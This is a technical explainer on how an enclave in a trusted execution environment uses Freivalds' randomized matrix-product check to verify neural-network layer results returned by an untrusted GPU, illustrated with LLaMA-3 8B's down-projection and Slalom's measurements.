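# How an Enclave Checks Neural-Network Results Returned by an Untrusted Accelerator

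## What the enclave sends out and what can come back wrong

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is processor hardware that isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and can prove to outsiders which program it runs. When someone sends data to a neural network on another company's server, a TEE can keep the computation out of the server owner's reach. Most TEEs are part of general-purpose processors (CPUs), but neural networks run fastest on graphics processors (GPUs), so many designs split the work between the two. A small program inside the TEE, called the enclave, controls the computation and sends the heavy arithmetic to a GPU that it does not trust. The results may come back wrong, by accident or by intent, and the enclave must detect this without redoing the arithmetic. Everything outside the enclave, including the operating system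 and the GPU, is called the host.

A TEE uses remote attestation to prove what it is running. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) describes the process. The hardware computes a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the firmware, the system software and the enclave's code. The chip signs this hash with a private key that stays on the chip. The user, or a service acting for the user, verifies the signature with the matching public key and compares the hash with that of the expected program. The user sends data only after these checks succeed. Attestation shows that a particular program started on genuine hardware. It does not show that the program is free of bugs, and it does not cover a GPU connected to that hardware.

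### Memory and speed inside a TEE

Early designs had little memory to work with. The first version of Intel's SGX, which protects a single process, offered about 128 MB, and a program that needed more had to move encrypted pages in and out, which slowed it greatly. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), the design most later ones are based on, reports that a small image classifier processed 16 images per second in an SGX enclave and 900 on a GPU.

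Memory is no longer the main obstacle. Later generations of SGX can protect 512 GB or more, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine with as much memory as the server can provide. A language model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, which fits in the 128 GB TDX machine that Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used for VeriAttn, a system for checking the attention step of language models. However, a TDX user has to trust the entire operating system inside the virtual machine, whereas an SGX enclave can use a thin library instead.

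The protection itself doesn't slow inference much today either, at least on one processor socket. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Llama 2 models in SGX and TDX on a single socket and found that throughput fell by less than 10% and latency rose by less than 20%, compared with the same CPU unprotected. Across two sockets, TDX's overhead rose to between 12% and 24%, and SGX's to as much as 230%.

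The remaining gap is between CPUs and GPUs. In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) found that a GPU ran 10 to 27 times as fast as TDX for responses of up to 800 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Chen and colleagues list an NVIDIA H20 GPU at over 145 trillion arithmetic operations per second and 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with roughly 1.2 trillion and 500 GB/s for a server CPU, though CPUs with built-in matrix units are faster at arithmetic. By these figures, the GPU does arithmetic about 120 times as fast but has only 8 times the memory bandwidth. Its advantage is therefore larger in prefill, when the model processes the whole prompt at once and arithmetic limits its speed, than in decoding, when the model produces one token at a time and spends most of the time reading weights from memory. Some recent GPUs have their own TEE,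 but the designs described here assume a GPU without one.

### One layer through the loop

A neural network does most of its arithmetic in its linear layers, which multiply an input by a fixed matrix of weights W. In VGG16, an image classifier, Tramèr and Boneh found that everything non-linear took about 1.5% of the computation on a single CPU thread. Linear layers can also be checked with little computation, using Freivalds' check with a secret random vector, while no comparable test exists for non-linear functions in general. The enclave therefore sends the linear layers to the accelerator and computes the rest itself. This division suits transformers, the architecture of nearly all language models, slightly less well because their attention step involves a large non-linear computation on long prompts.

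The example throughout is one layer, the down-projection in LLaMA-3 8B. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), this model has 32 blocks and represents each token by 4,096 numbers. A feed-forward stage in every block widens these to 14,336, applies a non-linear function, and then uses the down-projection to narrow them back to 4,096. The down-projection matrix has 14,336 × 4,096 entries, or 58.7 million weights, which occupy about 117 MB at 16 bits each. Just one of the model's 32 down-projection matrices would nearly fill the protected memory of the first SGX.

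For one token, the layer passes through the loop as follows.

1. The enclave holds the input x, a vector of 14,336 numbers that it has just computed with the non-linear function. It copies x from its private memory to a shared region that the GPU can read.
2. The host multiplies x by W and returns 4,096 numbers, the claimed output ŷ.
3. The enclave copies ŷ into private memory, so that the host cannot change it after the check, and tests whether ŷ is the product of W and x. If the test fails, the enclave stops.
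4. If the test succeeds, the enclave adds ŷ to the running representation of the token, normalises the result (a non-linear step) and sends it out as the input of the next linear layer.

The enclave prepares every input itself, from results that have already passed its checks. An error in an earlier layer therefore cannot mask an error in a later one, and the enclave can check each layer separately.

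### The adversary and the faults

The adversary controls the operating system, the GPU and its drivers, and all traffic to and from the enclave, but cannot read or change the enclave's memory. It may be the cloud provider, a rogue administrator or an intruder. A designer should assume that it knows the checking procedure and the weights, that it sees each input before choosing an answer, and that it may compute honestly for months in order to cheat once. Almost the only thing it does not know is the random numbers the enclave has drawn, and the randomised checks depend on their secrecy. Some designs assume a much weaker adversary. Batan Arachchige and colleagues, reasoning that providers care about their reputation, take the GPU to be "honest-but-curious", meaning that it may spy on the data but computes correctly, so its results need no checking.

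The most obvious motive for cheating is money. A provider that sells access to a model with 405 billion weights can save money by running the 70-billion version or by rounding the weights to 8 bits, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. Customers can hardly tell from the text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the output of original models from that of their 8-bit versions, and accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance. There is some evidence that providers do substitute models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 endpoints of unofficial resellers, and 45.83% of them failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity. Such tests are probabilistic, so a failure makes substitution plausible but doesn't prove it.

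An enclave is much better placed than these customers because it sees the output of every layer. If the host uses an 8-bit copy of the down-projection, nearly all 4,096 outputs are slightly wrong. These errors can be hard to distinguish from correct results where an honest host's rounding also produces small differences.

A host could instead keep the model but alter some of its weights, perhaps to plant a backdoor that changes the answer only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. The enclave tests the product for the current input, not the host's copy of the matrix. If the altered matrix happens to give the right product for that input, the test correctly passes.

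The host could also compute everything correctly and then change a single output, which produces one large error instead of thousands of small ones. An enclave that spot-checked the result by recomputing 41 of the 4,096 outputs, chosen at random, would miss the change 99 times in 100.

Finally, hardware can return wrong results by accident. In silent data corruption, a processor returns a wrong result without signalling an error. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, cite it as the cause of 1.4% of unexpected GPU interruptions during the training of Llama 3. They also simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU and examined about 600 million corrupted values. Only 1.01% were infinities or "not a number", the signs that software usually looks for. About half were zeros, and the rest looked like ordinary numbers. These proportions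 come from simulated faults and are not rates in the field, but they suggest that screening for infinities and "not a number" would miss nearly all corrupted values. A check that withstands a deliberate adversary also covers these accidental errors.

### Integrity as a probability

Integrity means that the enclave either outputs the correct result or stops. Randomised checks can only guarantee this up to a small probability, and Tramèr and Boneh build that into the definition. Write F(x) for the correct output of the model F on input x, and ⊥ for stopping without an answer. A scheme has t-integrity if, for every model F, every input x and every adversary with feasible computing power,

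Pr[the enclave outputs some ỹ that is neither F(x) nor ⊥] < t.

The probability is over the enclave's own random choices. A bound of one in a million means that an adversary using the best available strategy gets a wrong answer accepted less than once in a million attempts. It does not measure how often hosts cheat or how often answers are wrong, and with an honest host no answers are wrong. A separate condition, correctness, requires the enclave to output F(x) when the host is honest. This condition is needed because an enclave that always stopped without giving an answer would have perfect integrity.

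A check's soundness error is the largest probability that a wrong result passes it. If a computation has n checks, each with soundness error ε, the chance that any wrong result passes is at most nε. Tramèr and Boneh set ε to about 2⁻⁴⁰ per layer, so in a 50-layer network the host's chance of getting a wrong result accepted is at most about 1 in 22 billion.

This definition does not protect against denial of service, because it counts the enclave stopping as a success. A host can refuse to answer, or return wrong results until the enclave gives up.

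The definition also assumes that the TEE works. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) objects that attestation only moves trust to the chip vendor's root keys and firmware and to the chip's resistance to side channels. Recent attacks lend this objection some support. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker inserts a device between the memory modules and their slots. Both exploit current TEEs' practice of encrypting the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, which only new hardware can change. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Someone who holds such a key could produce a valid attestation for a fake enclave that performs no checks.

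Side channels, which leak information through timing or memory access patterns, mainly threaten secrecy. They can also undermine integrity if they reveal the random numbers used in a check. Tramèr and Boneh considered this a minor concern because a neural network performs the same operations whatever its input. Their argument is reasonable for leaks through access patterns, but it doesn't apply to the TEE.fail attack, which reads the encrypted memory traffic itself.

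The last gap is that someone could give the enclave the wrong weights at the start. The enclave checks results against that W, so every later check would accept results computed with the wrong weights. To prevent this, the model's owner publishes a hash of the weights as a commitment, and the enclave verifies its own copy against it. A match shows that the weights are the agreed ones, but not whether the model is good.

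### Integrity is not secrecy

Integrity does not guarantee secrecy of inputs, which means that the host learns nothing about the user's data, or secrecy of weights, which means that it learns nothing about the model beyond such things as its size. Many systems offer some combination of the three, which makes them easy to confuse. In the loop above, the host receives x in the clear. Batan Arachchige and colleagues show how much such data can reveal, with an attack that reconstructed prompts from unmasked intermediate vectors with almost 80% accuracy. Secrecy does not guarantee integrity either, because a host that sees only disguised data can still return a wrong product.

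*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) has one mode that only verifies results and another that also hides the inputs. Its trusted side is the user's own computer or a trusted GPU, but the logic is the same as for an enclave. The paper contrasts this system with MOSAIC, which hides both inputs and weights but verifies nothing.

| System | Integrity | Inputs hidden from host | Weights hidden from host |
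|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom, by Tramèr and Boneh | yes | optional | no |
| VeriAttn, by Chen and colleagues | yes | no | no |
| Maverick, by Merbaum and colleagues | yes | optional | no |
| SpliTEE, by Batan Arachchige and colleagues | no | yes | no |
| MOSAIC | no | yes | yes |

### What a check may cost

Sending a layer out makes sense only if preparing and transferring the data, waiting for the host and checking the result together take less time than computing the layer inside the enclave. Work that the enclave can do once, before any input arrives, does not count towards this total.

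The hardware figures from Chen and colleagues give a rough idea of how much time is available to check the down-projection. For a prompt of 6,000 tokens, a CPU at 1.2 trillion operations per second needs about 0.6 seconds to compute it. Moving the 221 MB of inputs and outputs takes about 0.02 seconds at the bandwidths measured on their TDX machine (32 GB/s from private to shared memory, 15 GB/s from there to the GPU), which leaves a lot of time for a check. For a single token in decoding, the CPU needs only about 0.23 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent reading the 117 MB of weights. The transfer takes a few microseconds plus the fixed delay of starting it, but a check that has to read all of W for every token takes about as long as computing the result on the CPU.

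The speedup from offloading varies widely. Slalom, with its checks included, achieved 6 to 20 times the throughput of running everything in SGX. On TDX, Batan Arachchige and colleagues achieved a speedup of nearly two times for language models, without any checks. Chen and colleagues found that applying the usual split between TEE and accelerator to the attention step alone could be slower than running the whole step inside the TEE.

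## Checking a matrix product with a secret random vector

The enclave can check the host's result for the down-projection without recomputing it. It multiplies the result by a random vector and compares the product with one it computes from the inputs, the weights and the same vector, in an order that avoids multiplying two matrices. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published this test in 1977. Chen and colleagues note that systems that send matrix products from a TEE to a GPU still typically use it.

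For a prompt of B tokens, the layer's inputs form a matrix X with B rows and 14,336 columns. The host returns a matrix Y with B rows and 4,096 columns, which should equal XW. The enclave checks this in the following steps.

1. It draws a secret vector r of 4,096 numbers, each chosen independently and uniformly from a set S.
2. It computes Wr, a vector of 14,336 numbers, and multiplies X by it. The result, X(Wr), has one number per token.
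3. It computes Yr, which also has one number per token.
4. It accepts Y if the two vectors agree in every entry, and otherwise stops.

In step 2, the enclave must compute X(Wr) by multiplying W by r first. Computing (XW)r would give the same value, but it would require the matrix multiplication that the check is meant to avoid.

All of this arithmetic uses a finite field, the integers modulo a prime p, so nothing is rounded. Floating-point results need a different comparison, with a tolerance. Tramèr and Boneh convert weights and inputs to integers and use p = 2²⁴ − 3, which is larger than any value that arises in their networks. Because the test compares numbers only modulo p, the host could add p to an output and still pass. The enclave therefore also has to bring each returned number into the field's standard range before using it.

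If Y is correct, Yr equals X(Wr) for every r, so an honest host always passes. A mismatch therefore proves that Y is wrong, but there is a small probability that a wrong Y also passes.

### Why a wrong product rarely passes

Let D = Y − XW be the error matrix, which the enclave never computes. The test passes exactly when Dr = 0. If Y is wrong, D has at least one non-zero entry, say dᵢⱼ in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then

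dᵢⱼrⱼ + c, where c is the sum of dᵢₖrₖ over all the other columns k.

Suppose the enclave draws rⱼ after all the other entries of r. The earlier draws determine c, and the expression is zero only if rⱼ = −c/dᵢⱼ. Whatever c is, at most one element of S equals this value, so the last draw picks it with probability at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of elements in S. A wrong product therefore passes with at most this probability. In the *CSE525* lecture notes, Alexandrova and Lei (2013) use this proof to illustrate the "principle of deferred decisions", which means fixing most of the random choices and analysing only the last.

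If the entries of r are 0 or 1, the bound is 1/2. The enclave can lower it by drawing entries from a larger range of numbers or by repeating the test. With k independent vectors, a wrong product passes all k tests with probability at most 1/|S|ᵏ, so the error shrinks exponentially while the work grows in proportion to k. The bound holds even against a host with unlimited computing power, provided the vectors are truly random. In practice the enclave expands a short secret seed with a cryptographic generator, so the guarantee also depends on the generator's security.

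Tramèr and Boneh take S to be the integers between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹ and test each layer twice, which gives their error of about 2⁻⁴⁰. A single vector could not achieve this, because S cannot have more than p elements and p is just under 2²⁴. They keep S smaller than p for speed. The product of a field element and a random number then stays below 2⁴³. Double-precision arithmetic represents integers exactly up to 2⁵³, so the enclave can add about a thousand such products before reducing the sum modulo p. They found that shrinking S further and adding repetitions was not worthwhile.

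The modulus has to be prime because the proof divides by dᵢⱼ. Suppose the enclave used ordinary 32-bit integer arithmetic, which works modulo 2³², and the host changed one output by 2³¹. The discrepancy in the test would be 2³¹rⱼ, which is zero modulo 2³² whenever rⱼ is even. The test would therefore miss the change for about half of all vectors, however large S was. If the vector's entries are all 0 or 1, the chance of missing an error is at most half even when the modulus is not prime. *Encounters in Symbolic Computation* (Kaltofen, 2024) proves this without division.

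### An example modulo 7

Let X have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let W have rows (2, 5) and (1, 3). The correct product XW modulo 7 has rows (4, 4) and (3, 6). Its bottom-right entry is 3·5 + 4·3 = 27, which leaves 6 when divided by 7. The host returns a matrix Y with rows (4, 4) and (3, 2), so only the bottom-right entry is wrong.

| r | Wr | X(Wr) | Yr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | (5, 4) | (6, 3) | (6, 5) | the second entries differ, so the enclave stops |
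| (2, 0) | (4, 2) | (1, 6) | (1, 6) | the vectors agree, so the enclave accepts a wrong result |

The error matrix is zero except for a 3 in the bottom-right corner (2 − 6 = −4, which is 3 modulo 7). The discrepancy in the second entry is therefore 3 times the second number in r, so it is 0 only when that number is 0. Of the 49 possible vectors, 7 have a 0 there, so the chance of missing the error is exactly 1/7, as the bound allows. With two independent vectors, the chance that both miss it is 1/49.

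Altering both entries of the second row does not improve the host's chance of escaping detection. If the errors are 3 and 5, the test misses them when 3r₁ + 5r₂ is a multiple of 7. For each of the seven values of r₂, exactly one value of r₁ satisfies this condition, so the test again misses the errors for 7 of the 49 vectors.

### One altered output or a substituted model

The same counting works for matrices of any size. If the enclave draws r from the whole field, a wrong product passes with probability exactly p⁻ᵗ, where t is the rank of D, the maximum number of linearly independent rows. A host that changes a single output in a 512-token prompt produces an error matrix of rank 1 and passes with probability 1/p, which is the worst case. A host that runs an 8-bit copy of the weights gets nearly every row wrong, usually in unrelated ways, so D has high rank and the host is far less likely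 to pass. For a single token, D has only one row, so the probability is 1/p whether one output is wrong or all 4,096 are.

The size of the numerical error doesn't matter either. In a finite field, an output that is off by 1 is as likely to cause a mismatch as one that is off by a million.

This depends on every entry of r being random. Merbaum and colleagues consider a cheaper test in which most entries are zero. If only 41 of the 4,096 entries are non-zero, the enclave needs just 41 columns of W, about 1% of the work. But it then ignores the other 4,055 outputs, so it misses a single altered output as often as a spot check of 41 outputs would. A full random vector mixes all the outputs for a token into one number, so a change to any of them changes that number, except in the rare case where the errors cancel. (Merbaum and colleagues repair the sparse test by first applying an error-correcting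 code, which spreads a single error over many positions.)

### Why the host must not know the vector

The proof assumes that D is fixed while r is still random. If the host knows r before it answers, it can choose errors that cancel. In the example above, a host that knows r = (2, 3) can add 3 and 5 to the entries of the second row and return (6, 4) in place of (3, 6). The second entry of Yr is 6·2 + 4·3 = 24, or 3 modulo 7, which is the value the enclave checks against.

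A host that knows r can set 4,095 of a token's down-projection outputs to any values and choose the last one so that the check still passes, provided the matching entry of r is not zero. Repeating the check hardly hinders a host that knows every vector. With two vectors, it needs only two outputs to pass both checks and can set the other 4,094 freely. The soundness error is 1 when the host knows the vectors, however large p is.

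Keeping r secret doesn't help if the host can predict it. If the enclave seeded its generator with the time of day, the host could try the likely seeds and compute r. A public r would be safe for one use if the enclave drew it after the host could no longer change Y. The enclave can ensure this order by copying Y into private memory before it draws r, as the trusted module does in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026). It can also draw r earlier and keep it secret.

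### Can the enclave do without randomness?

The test, from Freivalds's 1977 paper "Probabilistic machines can use less running time", was one of the first published uses of randomness in an algorithm. According to Kaltofen, the version Freivalds presented at a 1979 conference in Olomouc may be the first randomised algorithm in linear algebra. In that version, each entry of the vector was chosen from −1 and 1. Freivalds gave a geometric argument that all vectors that fail to reveal an error lie in a hyperplane perpendicular to a non-zero row of D, and that at most half of the possible vectors lie in that hyperplane.

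The test takes on the order of n² steps for two n × n matrices. The fastest multiplication method known in 1977, Strassen's, took about n^2.81 (*Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products*, 2016). Later methods lowered the exponent to 2.371339, and in 2026 OpenAI proved that 9/4 is enough. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extends that result to every field. OpenAI also claims in a preprint of 24 November that no method can go below 9/4 (described in Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). If that proof holds, multiplication can never be as fast as the test, at least for large matrices over the real or complex numbers.

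*Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2023) recounts decades of attempts to get the same saving with less randomness or none. Chen Xiangle (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent*, proved that, over the real numbers, a check that uses no randomness and never errs needs essentially as many steps as multiplication itself, so the saving there comes entirely from accepting a small chance of error. The proof does not settle the question for a fixed finite field, which is where an enclave would do the arithmetic.

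Checks that use no randomness can be fast if few entries are wrong. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* gives one that takes on the order of n² steps when at most one entry is wrong. This might suit accidental hardware faults, but a dishonest host could corrupt more than one entry.

In 1993 Kimbrel and Sinha used much less randomness by building the whole vector from the powers 1, z, z², … of one random number z. Multiplying a row of D by this vector gives a polynomial in z, and a non-zero polynomial of degree n − 1 has at most n − 1 roots. For the down-projection, this raises the error bound from 1/|S| to 4,095/|S|. There is little reason to accept this weaker bound in an enclave, because the enclave can generate 4,096 independent-looking numbers from a short seed.

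### The cost for a prompt

For a prompt of 512 tokens, the host performs 512 × 14,336 × 4,096 multiplications, about 30 billion. The enclave's check needs far fewer:

- 58.7 million for Wr, one for each weight
- 7.3 million to multiply X by Wr
- 2.1 million for Yr

The enclave does 68 million multiplications in total, about 440 times fewer than the host. Most of them go into computing Wr, which takes the same number however long the prompt is, so this ratio grows with the number of tokens. It approaches a limit of about 3,200 because the enclave has to use every input and output at least once.

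| Tokens checked together | Multiplications to compute | Multiplications to check once | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.7 million | 58.7 million | none |
| 8 | 470 million | 58.9 million | 8 times |
| 512 | 30.1 billion | 68.2 million | 441 times |
| 6,000 | 352 billion | 169 million | 2,081 times |

For a single token, the check takes more work than computing the answer directly. To compute the answer, the enclave would multiply each of the 58.7 million weights by one number from the input. Computing Wr takes just as many multiplications, with numbers from r instead, and the rest of the test takes another 18,432. Decoding normally produces one token at a time for each user, because each token depends on the previous one. A server that answers several users at once can check their tokens together, and with eight users the check takes about an eighth as many multiplications as the computation.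 The enclave can also compute Wr in advance, since it does not depend on the input.

Operation counts overstate the saving in time. A processor multiplying two matrices can use each weight many times after reading it from memory, but computing Wr uses each weight only once, so reading takes most of the time. At the peak CPU speeds that Chen and colleagues list, computing the layer for 512 tokens takes about 50 milliseconds, while reading W, X and Y once takes about 0.27 milliseconds at 16 bits per number. The saving is therefore roughly 180-fold rather than 440-fold, and the modular arithmetic would reduce it further.

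Measured savings can be much smaller than the multiplication count suggests. For square matrices with 2,048 rows, two repetitions of the check need about 1/340 as many multiplications as computing the product. Yet Tramèr and Boneh found that, for matrices up to that size, checking inside SGX was only 4 to 8 times as fast as computing there. On the same processor outside SGX, checking was 10 to 100 times as fast, with a greater advantage for larger matrices, so much of the shortfall seems to come from the old SGX hardware rather than the test.

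To avoid rereading the weight matrix W for every repetition, the enclave can place its k vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix and multiply W by that matrix once. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that, with ten vectors on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, this was 6 to 7 times as fast as ten separate passes with the same amount of arithmetic. With separate passes on small matrices, the check took at least twice as long as the multiplication it was checking on every platform tested.

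### Combining the tokens instead of the outputs

The enclave can also apply the random vector from the left. It draws a vector s with one secret number for each of the 512 tokens, multiplies each row of X by its token's number, and adds the rows to get a single combined input, sX. It combines the rows of Y in the same way, then compares the 4,096 numbers in (sX)W with those in sY. The proof is the same with rows and columns exchanged, and the check still takes 68 million multiplications.

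In the left-hand version, the enclave runs the layer once, on the combined input. This method is easy to apply to any linear layer, because the enclave can use its ordinary code for that layer without writing out the weights as a matrix. But the enclave cannot compute (sX)W in advance, because it depends on the inputs, and with a single token the method amounts to recomputing the answer.

This version could exceed the first SGX's memory limit of 128 MB. At 16 bits per number, the weights take 117 MB, and the inputs and outputs for 512 tokens take another 19 MB. Consistent with this, Tramèr and Boneh found that checking in batches worked in SGX only for layers with small memory needs, and worked much better on the same processor outside SGX.

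### Convolutions

Image classifiers such as VGG16 consist mostly of convolutions. A convolution moves a small window, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the image and multiplies the numbers inside it by the same weights at every position. Each pixel has several numbers, called channels, and the layer produces a new set of channels. Copying the contents of each window into a row of a matrix turns the convolution into an ordinary matrix product with one row per position. A single image therefore provides a batch of rows, so the check can save work even when there is only one image.

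The enclave can do this check without building this large matrix. The weights consist of one filter per output channel. The enclave draws one random number per channel, multiplies each filter by its channel's number, and adds the results to get a single filter, Ws. It then convolves the image with Ws, sums the host's output channels weighted by the same random numbers, and compares the two results at every position.

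For a VGG16 layer with 28 × 28 positions, 3 × 3 windows, and 512 input and 512 output channels, the host performs about 1.85 billion multiplications. The enclave performs 6.4 million, about 290 times fewer: 2.4 million to combine the filters, 3.6 million to convolve the image with the result, and 0.4 million to combine the outputs. For a batch of images, the enclave can also combine the images with a second random vector before the convolution. An error could then cancel in either step, so the bound on the probability of missing it rises to 2/|S|.

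The saving is smaller when a layer does little arithmetic for each number it handles. MobileNet, a classifier for phones, replaces each ordinary convolution with two that need less computation. One filters every channel separately, and the other mixes the channels at each position. Normally a non-linear function sits between them, so the enclave has to check them separately. Tramèr and Boneh also tested a variant without that function, in which the two steps form a single linear operation. The enclave can then check the final output without receiving the intermediate result.

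## Checking one token at a time

In decoding, an ordinary Freivalds check of the down-projection takes more work than the layer itself, because the enclave has to compute Wr to check a single token. Slalom (Tramèr and Boneh) instead has the enclave compute Wr once, before any input arrives, and reuse it for every token. This works because the weights stay fixed during inference and the enclave can keep r secret from one token to the next.

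### The precomputed check

For the down-projection, the check works as follows.

1. When the enclave loads the model, it draws r, a vector of 4,096 random numbers, and computes Wr, which has 14,336. It keeps both in private memory.
2. For each token, it sends out the input x and copies the host's claimed output y into private memory.
3. It computes two sums of products, x·(Wr) and y·r, and accepts y if they are equal.

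In the earlier example modulo 7, r = (2, 3) gave Wr = (5, 4). For the token x = (1, 2), the enclave computes 1·5 + 2·4 = 13, or 6 modulo 7. The correct output (4, 4) gives 4·2 + 4·3 = 20, which is also 6 modulo 7. The enclave reuses r and Wr for the next token, x = (3, 4), and computes 3·5 + 4·4 = 31, or 3 modulo 7. The accelerator returns the wrong output (3, 2), which gives 3·2 + 2·3 = 12, or 5 modulo 7, so the enclave detects the mismatch and stops.

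Each repetition takes 14,336 + 4,096 = 18,432 multiplications, about 3,200 times fewer than the 58.7 million needed to compute the layer. A wrong output still passes with probability at most 1/|S|, no matter when the enclave computes Wr, because the proof requires only that the host's error is independent of r.

The enclave has to compute Wr itself, because the host would learn r if it did the computation. An enclave with little memory can work through W one block at a time. It copies a block into private memory, adds it to the hash that it will compare with the owner's commitment, multiplies it by r and then discards the block. Once the enclave has Wr, it no longer needs W for checking. If the owner changes the weights, the enclave has to repeat the process. Tramèr and Boneh give this as one reason the method is hard to apply to training, where the weights change after every batch.

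The method also speeds up checking convolutions. For the VGG16 layer with 28 × 28 positions and 512 channels, the check takes 6.4 million multiplications without preparation. With preparation, a single random vector covers every position and channel of the output, and the check takes 0.8 million. But the enclave has to store one number for each value in the layer's input, about 400,000 for this layer.

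### The cost for a whole language model

LLaMA-3 8B has seven weight matrices in each of its 32 blocks. Four are in the attention step, and three are in the feed-forward step, where the "gate" and "up" matrices come before the down-projection. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, attention has 32 query heads but only 8 key/value heads, so the key and value matrices each have a quarter as many outputs as the query matrix.

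| Matrix | Inputs | Outputs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 4.2 million |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 4.2 million |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 58.7 million |
| Up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 58.7 million |
| Down-projection | 14,336 | 4,096 | 58.7 million |
| One block | 38,912 | 43,008 | 218.1 million |

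The inputs and outputs of one block contain 81,920 numbers in total, and those of all 32 blocks contain 2,621,440. For each repetition of the check, the enclave stores that many values and does that many multiplications per token. The blocks contain 6.98 billion weights, so one repetition takes about 2,700 times fewer multiplications than the computation it checks. The final layer, which scores the roughly 128,000 possible next tokens, adds 5% to the check.

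With two repetitions and four bytes per number, the enclave stores 21 MB, compared with 14 GB for the weights at 16 bits each. It can reduce the 21 MB to about 10 MB, nearly all of it for the products Wr, by using the same r for every layer, as Tramèr and Boneh do, or by regenerating r from a short seed.

Now that a TEE can hold the whole model, the precomputed check mostly saves the time spent reading the weights. At the 500 GB/s of memory bandwidth that Chen and colleagues list for a server CPU, reading 14 GB of weights takes 28 milliseconds per token, while reading the 21 MB needed for the check takes 0.04 milliseconds.

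The check then takes so little computation that other delays limit the speed. The GPU needs 3.5 milliseconds to read the same weights at 4 TB/s, so offloading can make decoding for one user at most about 8 times as fast, however quick the check is. The enclave must also exchange data with the GPU once per matrix, or 224 times per token. A fixed delay of ten microseconds per exchange would add more than 2 milliseconds per token. Merbaum and colleagues reduce the number of exchanges in Maverick by stacking matrices that share an input. The query, key and value matrices become one matrix, and the gate and up matrices become another. For LLaMA-3 8B, this would leave 128 exchanges per token. It would also cut the check to 2.2 million multiplications per repetition, because the enclave would multiply each shared input only once.

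### Slalom's measurements

Tramèr and Boneh tested the precomputed check on image classifiers, using a desktop processor with SGX (an Intel Core i7-6700) and an Nvidia Titan XP GPU. The enclave ran on a single thread and repeated each check twice. They compared the throughput of this setup, in images per second, with that of the same enclave running the whole network by itself.

| Network | Speedup with checks | Speedup with checks and hidden inputs |
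|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 times | 10.7 times |
| MobileNet | 3.6 times | not given |
| MobileNet without the intermediate function | 6.4 times | 4.1 times |
| ResNets with 18 to 152 layers | 6.6 to 14.4 times | 4.4 to 9.0 times |

VGG16 gained the most. Its weights take up about 550 MB, more than the 128 MB that SGX could protect, while the stored products needed only 36 MB. On the same processor outside SGX, where the memory limit does not apply, the speedup for VGG16 was still 19.5 times, so the limit doesn't explain the whole gain.

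Hiding the inputs roughly halved the gain for VGG16. The enclave adds a random mask to each input before sending it out, and later subtracts the mask's effect from the result. Both steps require more reading and writing of enclave memory, which was slow in SGX. (The ResNet figures for hidden inputs come from a preliminary version that did the same operations but without correctly constructed masks.)

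MobileNet gained least because it does so little arithmetic per number. Its channel-by-channel convolutions use a 3 × 3 window, so they take 9 multiplications for each input number. Each repetition of the check takes one multiplication for each input and each output. With two repetitions and as many outputs as inputs, that is 4 multiplications per input number, so the enclave saves little more than half the work. In the convolutions that mix channels, each input number contributes to every output channel, often several hundred, so the saving is much larger. The modified network gained more because the enclave can check the two kinds of convolution as one operation. Window size also mattered for the ResNets. The versions with 18 and 34 layers, which use 3 × 3 windows, saved more than the larger ones, which mainly mix channels at single positions. Even so, adding layers usually raised the speedup,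 because the added layers are those with the most channels.

Slalom uses a GPU as well as a CPU, so comparing it with a CPU alone might seem to favour it unfairly, and Tramèr and Boneh therefore also estimated energy use. The GPU drew 85 watts and the CPU 30, but the GPU was busy for at most 10% of the time, while the enclave's checks and masking took up the rest. By this estimate, Slalom processed 3.4 to 17.1 times as many images per unit of energy as the enclave alone.

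The exact speedups are specific to that hardware. SGX enclaves could not create threads, and when Tramèr and Boneh ran several copies of VGG16 in parallel inside SGX, they got no speedup. The reasoning about arithmetic per number still applies, and the down-projection suits the check very well because each of its inputs takes part in 4,096 multiplications.

### Using one secret vector many times

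Slalom uses the same r for every layer and every input. If n checks each have soundness error ε, their combined soundness error is at most nε, even when they share r.

The host can see whether the enclave continues or stops after each answer, and might use this to choose errors that are more likely to pass. *INTERPOL* (Sahraei and Avestimehr, 2019) showed that this hardly helps. It studied a user who evaluates polynomials with a server's help, using a method based on the same precomputed matrix-vector check. Even if the server learns the outcome after each of m answers, its chance of getting at least one wrong answer accepted is at most mε. A server that learns nothing and answers at random succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is almost the same when mε is small.

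This holds because the host can predict the result of every check before its first success. Until then, every wrong answer fails and every correct one passes, so the host could have chosen its whole list of errors before it started. That list is independent of r, and each error on it passes with probability at most ε.

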